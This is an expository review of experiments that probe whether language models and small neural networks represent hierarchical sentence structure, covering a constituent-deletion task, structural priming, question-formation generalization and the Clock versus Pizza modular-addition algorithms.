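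In another test, it correctly rejected all eleven ungrammatical sentences on a list but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. One of those three was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which is also ungrammatical under classic theories of reflexive pronouns. People also make some of its other errors. The model reported no structural error in "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", a kind of sentence that linguists call a comparative illusion because many speakers accept it until they try to work out what it means.

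At least one of the reported errors has since disappeared. Futrell and Mahowald tried a "glart" question on newer models in 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended. It added that the answer might change if "glart" assigned its subject and object differently from "please". Futrell and Mahowald do not generally endorse judging models by single prompts, and their check doesn't settle whether the other errors persist. Newer models still make some mistakes of this general kind. *M-GATE* (2026) consists partly of grammar questions that linguists wrote and selected for being difficult for current frontier models. This selection shows that difficult cases exist, but not how often a model would go wrong on ordinary sentences.

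## Behavioural experiments designed to expose hidden structure

An experimenter can learn something about a system's internals from its outputs by starting with competing hypotheses and finding a task on which they predict different outputs. Grammar benchmarks seldom provide such a task, because linear rules pass many of the same sentence pairs as a model that nests phrases would.

Suppose someone turns "She had an idea" into "She had", and you have to do the same to "We put some orders together". The rule could be to drop the last two words, which gives "We put some", or to drop the noun phrase after the verb, which gives "We put together". Both rules fit the example, so your answer is some evidence of how you divided up the sentence.

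### John's way of speaking

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) built an experiment on this choice in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, in September 2025. The prompt describes a man called John who has developed a special way of speaking. It contains one ordinary sentence and John's version of it, followed by a request for John's version of a second sentence. It doesn't mention phrases or the fact that John leaves words out.

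John's version always lacks one complete constituent, and the remaining words usually don't form good English. Liu and colleagues designed it this way because language models learn to produce well-formed text, so a model is unlikely to find the answer by writing what it normally writes.

The final study had 372 human participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025). They were native speakers of English or Chinese, or Chinese speakers who also knew English. The main model was a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which took 7,200 separate tests per language in the first experiment. Most test sentences came from treebanks, collections of newspaper and magazine text in which linguists have drawn each sentence's syntax tree.

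The main measure is the constituent rate, the share of all answers in which the missing words form one complete constituent. The rate expected by chance is well above zero. For example, "We put some orders together" contains nine runs of adjacent words that are longer than one word and shorter than the sentence. Two of them, "some orders" and "put some orders together", are constituents, so a random choice among the nine would succeed 22% of the time. The researchers estimated the chance rate for their own sentences by deleting random runs of words and repeating the simulation 1,000 times.

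People and ChatGPT both beat chance in both languages. The *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the article gives ChatGPT's rates:

| What John's example lacked | English, one example | English, several examples | Chinese, one example | Chinese, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noun phrase inside a verb phrase | 61.8% | 78.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Any kind of constituent | 55.0% | 70.2% | 47.9% | 51.3% |

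The rate at which people removed a constituent from treebank sentences was often below 75%. Many of the failures came from adding words, reordering them or changing nothing. In the first experiment, people made these errors in about 17% of trials, and they wrongly divided the sentence by removing a multiword string that was not a constituent in only 7.3%. On short, simple sentences, the constituent rate reached 99%.

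GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3, all now old models, gave broadly similar results on the version with arbitrary constituents.

### Which phrase to delete

A single example leaves open which constituent to remove. Take "The old man looked at the window", one of the test sentences, whose second half has this structure:

[ looked [ at [ the window ] ] ]

Suppose John's example left out a noun phrase directly inside a verb phrase, such as "an idea" in "had an idea". One might conclude that John drops noun phrases, which gives "The old man looked at". The researchers call this the node-category rule. One might instead conclude that he drops whatever sits beside the verb directly inside the verb phrase, which gives "The old man looked". This is the parent-category rule, because it depends on the larger phrase containing the deleted one.

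People and ChatGPT both mostly followed the parent-category rule in English and leaned towards the node-category rule in Chinese. The difference remained when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Chinese and English sentences that had the same structure and word order. Native Chinese speakers switched to the parent-category rule when they took the test in English. The preference therefore depends on the language of the test, not on the speaker's first language or the structure of the particular sentences. The researchers suggest that people and models analyse English from larger phrases down to smaller ones and Chinese from smaller phrases up, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

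People and ChatGPT also behaved similarly on individual sentences. The share of people who removed only the noun phrase ranged from 0% to 33% across the English sentences and from 29% to 90% across the Chinese ones. ChatGPT's shares correlated with theirs at 0.45 in English and 0.81 in Chinese. Both were also more likely to keep the preposition if it formed a familiar pair with the verb, as in "look at".

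The high scores on these simple sentences are weak evidence for nesting. In the examples, the verb came directly before the final noun phrase, as in "These people have different agendas". In every test sentence, a preposition and a noun phrase followed the verb. Keeping everything up to the verb, or everything up to the preposition, would therefore always delete a constituent. Both are linear rules that need only the parts of speech. The treebank sentences are harder to handle this way, because the deleted phrase may come from the middle, leaving, for example, "We put together".

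### Trees from hundreds of deletions

Liu and colleagues also tried to recover whole trees. They paired one test sentence with many different examples from John, which prompted different deletions, and pooled the answers. Their illustration uses "John found the cat" and 1,000 hypothetical answers:

| Deleted words | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| the cat | 530 |
| found the cat | 440 |
| John found | 30 |

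The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two strings as constituents, so it explains 970 of the 1,000 answers. The tree [[John found] [the cat]] contains the first and third, and explains 560. An algorithm searches all possible binary trees and returns the one that explains the most answers.

The researchers did this for 60 sentences per language with ChatGPT and 12 with people. In the preprint, the best trees explained about 80% of the deletions. They also resembled the linguists' trees more closely than trees built from random deletions did. The researchers measured resemblance with the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared constituents divided by the total number in both trees. If only groups of two or more words count, the two trees above have three constituents each and share two, so their score is (2 × 2)/(3 + 3), or about 0.67. Two trees can score fairly high even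 if they disagree about the main division of a sentence.

The algorithm returns a tree whatever the answers are, so the evidence is how well the trees fit compared with chance. But a Language Log commenter, "magni", pointed out that recognising one constituent is not the same as representing a whole sentence as a nested tree. Each answer in the study removes one string, and the researchers assembled the tree from many answers. The commenter suggested that a model might pick the most cohesive chunk of words, which tends to be a constituent.

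It is easy to show how far such a system could get. Suppose it stores only how strongly each word is linked to the next:

John –1– found –2– the –3– cat

It then deletes any run of words whose internal links are all stronger than the links at its edges. "The cat" qualifies because its internal link (3) is stronger than the link at its edge (2). "Found the cat" qualifies because its internal links (2 and 3) are both stronger than the link at its edge (1). "John found" doesn't qualify because its internal link (1) is weaker than the link at its edge (2). The deletions would yield the tree [John [found [the cat]]] and fit it perfectly.

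An investigator would recover a tree from any sentence in which no two links are equally strong, because any two of the system's chunks are either nested or separate. If two chunks partly overlapped, each would have an edge inside the other, so each of the links at those two edges would have to be stronger than the other, which is impossible. The list of link strengths arguably represents the tree, since the tree can be read off it, but the list has no noun phrases or verb phrases, and the strengths could come entirely from how often words occur together.

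The study also found that different examples from John lead to different deletions, and that the favoured rule differs between English and Chinese. Link strengths alone would not explain these findings, because the system would also need some way to match the type of phrase.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether meaning held the chunks together, using pairs such as "The guy caught the rat with a scar" and "The guy caught the rat with a trap". Only "the rat with a scar" makes sense as a unit. Native speakers deleted the two kinds of string about equally often, and ChatGPT deleted the implausible ones slightly more often. So cohesion of meaning probably isn't the main explanation, at least for these sentences. The remaining explanation is cohesion based on how often words and parts of speech appear together, which the study did not test directly.

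### Objections and replies

Some of the reviewers' objections were that ChatGPT's training text was secret and might have included the treebanks, or linguistics articles with labelled phrases, and that the model might have been applying grammar it had read about. The researchers responded with three analyses.

The researchers wrote grammatical nonsense such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", which was very unlikely to be in any training text. ChatGPT still deleted constituents more often than chance, but in English it refused to answer more than a third of the time. After a reviewer objected to how much removing the meaning had hurt performance, the researchers used examples from John whose structure was closer to the test sentence. The rate of constituent deletion rose above 70%. But the new version was less discriminating, because its sentences were of a simple type in which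 a response that stops after the verb or the preposition always deletes a constituent.

They next analysed familiar word pairs like "look at". Treebank labels don't record how familiar a pair is, so familiarity should not have affected a model that only applied those labels.

The last analysis compared the trees ChatGPT drew when asked with those recovered from its deletions. The two sets were about equally close to the linguists' trees, but the drawn trees explained its deletions significantly worse, and the two kinds of tree were not reliably accurate on the same sentences. This is the most useful of the three replies because it suggests that ChatGPT was not silently parsing each sentence the way it would if asked. It doesn't show that annotated text had no influence on the model. A reviewer made that point about the first two analyses, and the researchers replied that they had meant to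 show only that the results extended to new sentences.

The same reviewer objected that "not a constituent" was too weak a rival hypothesis. In response, Liu and colleagues compared five properties of the deleted words and of the words left behind, to see which best distinguished real answers from random deletions. Three properties were based on trees. One was whether the words formed a constituent, and the other two came from dependency grammar, which links words directly to each other without grouping them into phrases. The remaining two properties were linear, namely the number of words and the position of the first word. Whether the deleted words formed a constituent was the best single indicator in every case except ChatGPT in Chinese, where the three tree-based properties did about equally well.

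The researchers then broadened their claim, replacing "constituency" in the title with "tree-structured". Length and starting position are not strong alternatives, though. The comparison included neither a measure of how cohesive the words were nor a rule such as "delete everything after the verb".

The wording of the prompt also affected ChatGPT's responses more than people's. The researchers tried versions about a stroke patient, an alien learning the language, a forgetful child, a robot and a parallel universe. When the speaker was a stroke patient, ChatGPT sometimes added "uh" and "um". It still deleted constituents more often than other strings in every version. Some of the variation in its responses therefore comes from how it interpreted the task, which makes its exact percentages hard to compare with human ones.

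A reviewer also asked why guessing how John talks should count as using language, since it is a puzzle about sentences. Liu and colleagues narrowed the claim again, replacing the phrase "active language use" with the statement that a tree-like representation can "actively contribute to behavior" in a task of this kind. The narrower claim is reasonable, but it leaves open whether ChatGPT uses the same representation when it writes an ordinary paragraph.

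### A network that had read nothing

To test whether the task requires prior knowledge of sentence structure, Liu and colleagues trained networks with no previous training on text. The networks received each word's position and a ready-made list of numbers describing the word, and learned the deletion task from examples with the correct answers.

The preprint used an LSTM, which did no better than chance after one example. In the first experiment, it reached the human rate after about 50 examples. In the other experiment, which used arbitrary constituents, it reached the human rate after about 10 examples in English but had not reached it after 700 in Chinese. A reviewer remarked that if 50 examples are enough, the task may not take much linguistic knowledge. The final version replaced the LSTM with a GPT-2 network that started from random weights. The new network needed between 100 and 500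 examples to match ChatGPT and people in the first experiment, and between 100 and 3,000 in the other.

According to the published abstract, models relying only on word properties and positions cannot explain the results. This is true of performance after one example. But the baseline networks eventually reached the same constituent rate, so the rate alone doesn't reveal whether a system started out with phrases. No one knows what the networks had learned by then. They might have learned a collection of linear cues, or something like phrases after seeing hundreds of deleted constituents.

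The rule preferences distinguish the systems better. The untrained GPT-2 favoured the node-category rule in both languages, even after 3,000 examples, whereas people and ChatGPT switched rules depending on the language. But ChatGPT had also been trained on an enormous amount of text, so a fairer comparison would be with a model trained on as much text that stored only statistics about short sequences of words.

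### One sentence makes another more likely

Psychologists have long used a different kind of experiment to study sentence structure. In 1986 Kathryn Bock had people read a sentence aloud and then describe an unrelated picture. There are two common ways to describe giving in English:

- Prepositional object: The boy gave the book to the girl.
- Double object: The boy gave the girl the book.

People tended to reuse whichever sentence structure they had just read, an effect called structural priming. It also occurs when the two sentences differ in content, so many researchers took it as evidence that people store something like phrase-structure rules, and that using a rule once makes it easier to use again.

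Applying the test to a language model requires only probabilities. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) describes the usual calculation. The researcher puts a first sentence, the prime, in front of each version of a target sentence and measures how probable each version is. The score for the prepositional version is its share of the two probabilities:

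score = P(prepositional target | prime) / [P(prepositional target | prime) + P(double-object target | prime)]

The numbers below are invented, in billionths:

| Prime | Prepositional target | Double-object target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Double object | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The difference of 0.1 is the priming effect. Dividing each target's probability by the sum of the two cancels anything that changes both by the same factor, such as the prime sharing a subject with both targets.

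Writing a sentence differs from scoring two prepared ones because the model can choose among many continuations at each step. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) reports that priming also occurred when models completed sentences themselves. Double-object sentences increased more in proportion to their starting level, while prepositional ones, which the models already produced more often, increased more in absolute terms. For example, if one structure rose from 10% to 15% of completions and another from 60% to 70%, the first would show the larger proportional increase and the second the larger absolute increase. People show a similar pattern, in which the rarer structure responds more strongly to priming.

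The same experiments found stronger priming when the sentences were semantically coherent, and primed completions repeated more of the prime's words and meanings. So the effect is not purely structural. Similarly, the choice of phrase in the deletion task depended partly on particular verbs and prepositions.

### Priming without phrases

Even purely structural priming need not involve constituents, because the two descriptions of giving also differ as flat sequences of parts of speech. "Gave the girl the book" is verb, determiner, noun, determiner, noun, while "gave the book to the girl" has a preposition before the second determiner. A system that remembered only such sequences would also show priming.

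Nielsen and Christiansen (2023), in *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?*, tested whether people respond to flat sequences. Participants saw three words at a time and decided as quickly as possible whether they could be part of an English sentence. The sequences that could were never constituents. For example, some participants saw "of the best" after "in a short", which has the same parts of speech in the same order, while others saw it after "and I must", which doesn't.

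The 40 participants in the first experiment took 849 milliseconds on average after a matching sequence and 881 after a non-matching one, a difference of 32. A second experiment, with 57 participants, added primes that had the right parts of speech in reverse order:

| Prime | Average response time |
|---|---|
| Same parts of speech, same order | 1,058 ms |
| Different parts of speech | 1,089 ms |
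| Same parts of speech, reversed | 1,116 ms |

The reversed primes show that order matters, not just the presence of, say, a pronoun and a conjunction. The evidence for the 31-millisecond advantage over primes with different parts of speech was weaker than in the first experiment, and the 95% interval just included zero. The advantage over reversed primes was clearer.

A sceptic could say that people fill in the missing parts of the phrase. "In a short" and "of the best" both begin a prepositional phrase, so a reader might build the same unfinished tree for each. Nielsen and Christiansen recognised this problem and turned to recorded telephone conversations, counting how often one speaker repeated a sequence of three parts of speech from the other's previous turn. They excluded repetitions of the same words and those that priming of whole constituents could explain. Speakers still repeated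 each other's sequences, and Nielsen and Christiansen took this as evidence that non-constituents are primed in real dialogue.

On 21 January 2026, Nielsen and Christiansen published *Evidence for the representation of non-hierarchical structures in language* in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the deletion study four months earlier. Nielsen told SciTechDaily that the paper's main contribution was showing that traditional rules of grammar cannot fully capture people's mental representation of language. Christiansen went further and suggested that flatter structure might be enough to account for language use in general.

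The priming results support the first claim much more directly than the second. If a flat sequence speeds up a response, people register flat sequences, but they may register phrases too. Conversely, participants in the deletion study preferred constituents, but they may also have had other ways of grouping words. The two findings are compatible, and a language model could likewise contain both kinds of structure.

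An increase in a model's double-object sentences after a double-object prime is not good evidence of constituents unless the experiment rules out priming by a flat sequence of parts of speech. The experiment could use a prime such as "sent him five very old maps" before the target "gave the girl the book". Both have a verb followed by two noun phrases, but their parts of speech line up only at the verb. If priming still occurred, it would be harder to attribute to a remembered sequence.

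### Two routes to the same corner

Keyon Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, introduced a test of consistency that draws on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which groups the beginnings of strings by what may follow them. A model that keeps track of the situation should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation, and a different set of continuations if the situations differ.

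In the bracket language, for example, "[" and "[()" leave the same bracket open, so the same strings can complete them. A model that allows a continuation after one but not the other isn't keeping track of the open brackets properly, even if it nearly always gets the next bracket right.

Next-step accuracy can hide such failures. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. If the columns are tall, a model that ignores the board and treats every column as legal will almost never be wrong.

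Their main experiment used street navigation in Manhattan. They trained transformers on sequences of turns between pairs of locations, some following the shortest route, some a slightly longer one and some wandering at random. The networks proposed legal turns nearly 100% of the time. But a network often accepted different continuations after two routes that had reached the same intersection with the same destination. None of the networks did well on the consistency tests overall, although the one trained on random routes did better than the others.

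The reconstructed street map that best fitted a network's routes included streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Detours also exposed the problem, because forcing a network to make an unexpected but legal turn about 1% of the time cut the share of successful trips from nearly all to about two-thirds.

A failure on this test is more informative than a pass. It shows, from behaviour alone, that the network doesn't consistently choose its turns from an accurate map. The network might still have a partial map, or one it uses only on familiar routes. A network trained on shortest routes could have such a map and still fail, because it has had little practice at recovering from wrong turns. A pass would show that the network's behaviour respects the right distinctions, but not how the network produces that behaviour.

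The test is also difficult to apply to ordinary language. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys that he lost" both take a plural verb, but their continuations have different probabilities because the phrases are about different things. A researcher would have to compare only the part of the prediction that depends on grammar, such as the relative probability of "is" and "are", and decide which differences to ignore.

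*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 follow-up by Vafa and other colleagues, examined what a trained network learns next. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets until it predicted their positions accurately, then gave it a little extra training on the forces acting on them. A network that had worked out Newton's law of gravity should have learned the forces easily and applied the law to new cases, but the transformer did not. The formula that best described its answers was not Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems. This is close to the evidence that Evans wanted for speakers, because it depends on how learning one thing affects others. Such a test requires access to the network's training as well as its outputs.

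## Trained networks that agree in their outputs and differ inside

Researchers who train a network from scratch can leave out the sentences that would distinguish two rules, train the network until it makes almost no mistakes on the rest, and then test it on the omitted sentences. Networks that score equally well on sentences like those in training sometimes follow different rules on the omitted ones. Other experiments use tasks with so few possible inputs that researchers can check them all, and networks that answer every input correctly may still compute the answers in different ways.

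### Questions that the training data left open

The best-studied experiment uses the two rules for English questions, one moving the first auxiliary verb and the other moving the main clause's. R. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen built the standard dataset, which Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, describe and reuse. It has three types of sentence:

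| Statement | Relative clause | Does the network see its question in training? |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | None | Yes |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | On the object | Yes |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | On the subject | No |

In half of the 100,000 training examples, the network must turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it must copy a statement. Sentences of the third type appear only in the copying examples. Both rules give the right question for every training example that requires one. They give different questions for 10,000 held-out sentences of the third type, where the linear rule produces, for example, "\*Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The researchers check whether the network begins its question with the right auxiliary. A network that uses the linear rule would score 100% on ordinary test sentences and 0% on the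 held-out ones, while one that uses the hierarchical rule would score 100% on both.

The second type of sentence rules out "move the last auxiliary", which would pick "do". But "move the first auxiliary that doesn't directly follow 'who' or 'that'" works for all three sentences without mentioning clauses. A perfect held-out score therefore excludes the simplest linear rule but not some contrived ones.

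In early studies, networks tended to learn the linear rule. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks had only limited success on the held-out questions, although an attention mechanism and extra syntactic cues in the data helped. In 2020 they reported that networks consistently learned the hierarchical rule only when they received a ready-made tree for each sentence. Petty and Frank's *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) extended the negative result to transformers. Networks seemed to need built-in trees to learn the hierarchical rule rather than the linear one.

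Ahuja and colleagues noticed that these experiments shared a training objective. The networks received the statement as input and were trained only to produce the question. A language model is trained to predict every token, including those of the statement. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question together have 21 tokens, counting punctuation and the marker that requests a question. The older objective covers only the question's 10 tokens, while the language-modelling objective covers all 21.

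Training transformers as language models greatly improved their accuracy on the held-out questions, which averaged about 75% over five runs with different random starting weights and reached 100% in some runs. With the same network settings, no run trained on any of four other objectives got every held-out question right. All the networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions. A recurrent network trained as a language model also learned the hierarchical rule, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

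One of the alternative objectives sometimes worked too. It trains the model to generate text as a language model does, but grades only the question. When the model had 12 layers instead of 6, three of the five runs with this objective were perfect. Still, language modelling was the only objective that did well on all five tasks, which also covered German questions, passives, changes of tense and subject-verb agreement.

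Futrell and Mahowald cite this history as an example of how a finding about shallow heuristics in earlier networks may not apply to later ones, and they call the language-modelling objective more realistic. The experiment undermines the claim that networks without built-in trees must generalize linearly. But the average of 75% means that networks with the same design, data and objective behaved differently after training.

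### Why predicting whole sentences might favour phrases

Predicting the words of a statement helps a network form the corresponding question. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that has to account for the whole sentence needs to capture many dependencies between words, and one system of nested phrases may do this more simply than a separate linear rule for each.

They tested the idea by comparing grammars with Bayes' rule:

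p(grammar | data) ∝ p(data | grammar) × p(grammar)

The last factor, the prior, is higher for grammars with fewer categories and rules. The factor before it, the likelihood, is higher for grammars that assign less probability to sentences that don't occur in the data. Multiplying the two balances simplicity against fit to the data.

The researchers used subject-verb agreement, as in "my zebra by the yaks swims", because pairs of statements and questions would need a more complicated kind of grammar. Their hierarchical grammar makes each verb agree with its subject, and their linear grammar makes it agree with the most recent noun. They also included a grammar that lists every sentence type (a sequence of parts of speech, such as determiner, singular noun, verb) and one that lets any part of speech follow any other. The two datasets, one with 120 sentence types and the other with 12, contained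 only types that both the hierarchical and linear grammars could generate.

The table gives logarithms, so the two factors add up instead of multiplying, and a total closer to zero is better.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
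| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better than the hierarchical one, but it scores worse overall because it needs 63 rules instead of 38. With 12 types, the any-order grammar scores best because the data vary too little for a closer fit to outweigh the extra rules it would require.

Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from each dataset behaved accordingly. Those trained on 120 types almost always made the main verb agree with its subject in new sentences where the two rules conflict. Those trained on 12 types did so about half the time, showing no preference for either rule. Making verbs agree with the first noun would also get every main verb right, so Ahuja and colleagues then required every verb in the sentence to be correct. The first-noun rule would score 33% on that test, and the transformers trained on 120 types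 did substantially better.

The account fits both datasets, but there are only two. It also depends on which grammars are compared. With 12 types, the hierarchical grammar still beats the linear one, so comparing only those two would have predicted hierarchical behaviour. Ahuja and colleagues get "no preference" only because the any-order grammar beats both, and the transformers are unlikely to have learned that grammar, which would allow three determiners in a row. The researchers say that their analysis concerns what an ideal learner would prefer, and that they make no claim about the algorithm inside the network.

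### Longer training and different data

The length of training also matters. Shikhar Murty and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained as language models began to use the hierarchical rule long after they had reached perfect accuracy on the training task. The ordinary test score stays at its maximum during that time, so it doesn't show that the network's answers to the held-out questions are changing.

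Ahuja and colleagues examined such a network during training by switching off some of its attention heads, the units that move information between positions, without changing any weights. After 15,000 training steps, the full network got 30% of the held-out questions right. It got all of them right with one selection of heads left on, and none with another selection, which still answered every ordinary question correctly, as the linear rule would. The kind of subnetwork that got every held-out question right had already appeared at around 9,000 steps, when the full network's held-out score was 5%, and both kinds remained for most of the training.

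These subnetworks seem to come from training rather than from the search, even though the researchers used 100 held-out sentences to choose the heads. The same search failed on networks with random weights. It also failed to find a linear-rule subnetwork after the researchers added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, even with 128 different search settings. The ambiguity of the original data therefore seems to allow both subnetworks to develop.

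So a network that usually answers by one rule may contain the means to answer by another, and the question of which rule it uses may not have a single answer. The subnetworks' labels also need some caution, because the researchers assigned them based on the subnetworks' answers, and the argument about contrived rules applies to parts of a network as much as to the whole. In networks with only one attention head per layer, the search generally found neither kind of subnetwork. Those networks did better on the held-out questions than networks with four heads, but nobody has explained how.

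The composition of the training data has a similar influence. According to Ahuja and colleagues, Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found that transformers acquired a hierarchical preference from earlier training on either Wikipedia or speech to children, but needed orders of magnitude less data when it was speech to children. In another study, Mueller and colleagues found that large language models given examples in the prompt generalized better if they had been trained on computer code. Training text that has nothing to do with questions could therefore make two models differ on unfamiliar types of question even when they score the same on a familiar type.

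### The same training a hundred times

Networks trained on identical data can also diverge. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen gave 100 copies of BERT, a transformer from Google, extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training examples were the same for every copy, but random factors such as their order varied. On the ordinary test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

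A further test used sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies on shared words would predict that it does. The networks' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A score of 84% on the ordinary test therefore gave almost no information about whether a network took account of who did what to whom.

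Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, compared networks whose structure is easier to inspect. These networks learn from plain text, but they are designed to construct a syntactic analysis of each sentence and use it to make predictions. The researchers trained each of three designs three times on the same text, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. The analyses varied significantly between runs of every design. We therefore can't infer which words a network groups together just from knowing that it builds hierarchical structure.

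As with the two question rules, telling such networks apart depends on thinking of the right input. McCoy and his colleagues found suitable inputs because they had a particular shortcut in mind.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Arithmetic modulo a number has few enough inputs that a researcher can check a network's answer to every one. Adding modulo 12 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, which gives only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. Among the networks that answered every sum correctly, some seemed to use one algorithm and others a different one.

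Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network works with their coordinates, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. It gets 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where the number 1 sits. Adding angles by means of coordinates requires multiplication:

- horizontal: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
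- vertical: 0.5 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, so the answer is 1.

The Pizza algorithm averages the coordinates instead, which gives (0.25, 0.07), a point close to the centre at an angle of 15°. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their average is (−0.93, −0.25), which is far from the centre, at an angle of 195°. The averages of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the nearest one, much like working out which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. Doubling either 15° or 195° gives the direction of the answer, 30°. The network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and its neurons can easily compute absolute values.

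The algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score, or logit. If θ is the size of one step around the circle, the scores are:

Clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the average from the centre. It is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't change which one wins:

| Sum | Clock score for 1 | Clock score for 0 or 2 | Pizza score for 1 | Pizza score for 0 or 2 |
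|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The exception is a pair of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7. Their average is the centre, so every candidate scores zero. An odd modulus like 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still give weak scores. The networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, which compensates for this because numbers far apart on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

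If a Clock network and a Pizza network both get every sum right, someone who sees only their answers can't tell them apart. They can if they also see the logits, because the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the two numbers being added only in a Pizza network. Zhong and colleagues measured how much that logit varies among sums with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. A value near 0 suggests Pizza and a value near 1 suggests Clock. Their two main examples scored 0.17 and 0.85.

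This success depends on knowing both algorithms and where their logits differ. A looser comparison could easily mislead. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted formulas of each kind to artificial tables of logits. The Clock-like formulas explained 81% of the variation in the Pizza table, and the Pizza formulas explained the same share in the Clock table. An investigator who knew only one of the algorithms might accept such a fit.

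### Two algorithms or one?

The network's design influenced which algorithm it learned. Training tended to produce Clock with ordinary attention, which can act as a form of multiplication, and Pizza when Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that every position counted equally. Some networks with intermediate settings seemed to combine the two.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They downloaded two of the original networks, one of each kind, grouped the neurons by circle, and examined the values entering each group as a whole after the attention step. If a network had already added the angles, the values for all the sums should form a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained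 hundreds more networks, and concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, describes the shared procedure in terms of the Chinese remainder theorem. A number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. If both remainders are 1, the number must be one of 1, 4, 7 and 10 and also one of 1, 5 and 9, so it is 1. The number 59 is prime and can't be split up this way, but a network can do something similar with its circles. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of likely candidates, and several circles combined single out one of them. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that use the same search method but store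 their data differently.

The evidence for a shared scheme is good, but the two kinds of network still differ in some respects. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also applied the original measures to their own networks. The values for individual networks overlapped, so neither measure could always classify a network correctly. As groups, however, the networks with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention differed moderately on the measure based on logits, and very strongly on the one that tests whether the two input numbers affect the logits in the same way. They also found that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum of the two numbers, as Clock would require.

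The remaining disagreement is partly about how finely to distinguish procedures, which Chomsky's claims about I-language also left open. Both teams could see every weight and output of the same networks, but they counted the procedures differently.

### The same skull from two networks

Picbreeder, a website where people bred images, provides a more visible example. Users chose their favourites from a screen of 15, and the program produced variations of them. Each image came from a small neural network that takes the position of a point and outputs its colour. Running the network on every point draws the whole picture, so the picture records the network's output for all of those inputs. One can also draw the activity of any neuron inside the network as a picture.

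*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw visually identical skulls. Users bred the first network until it drew the skull. The second had the same layout but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The networks' internal pictures differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output.

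The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the bred network, one weight made the mouth taller or shorter, another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the two sides alike. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke the symmetry. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the bred apple network swung the stem from side to side without changing the rest, while weights that changed the size of the trained network's apple also changed its stem. The researchers chose which examples to print but published the complete set.

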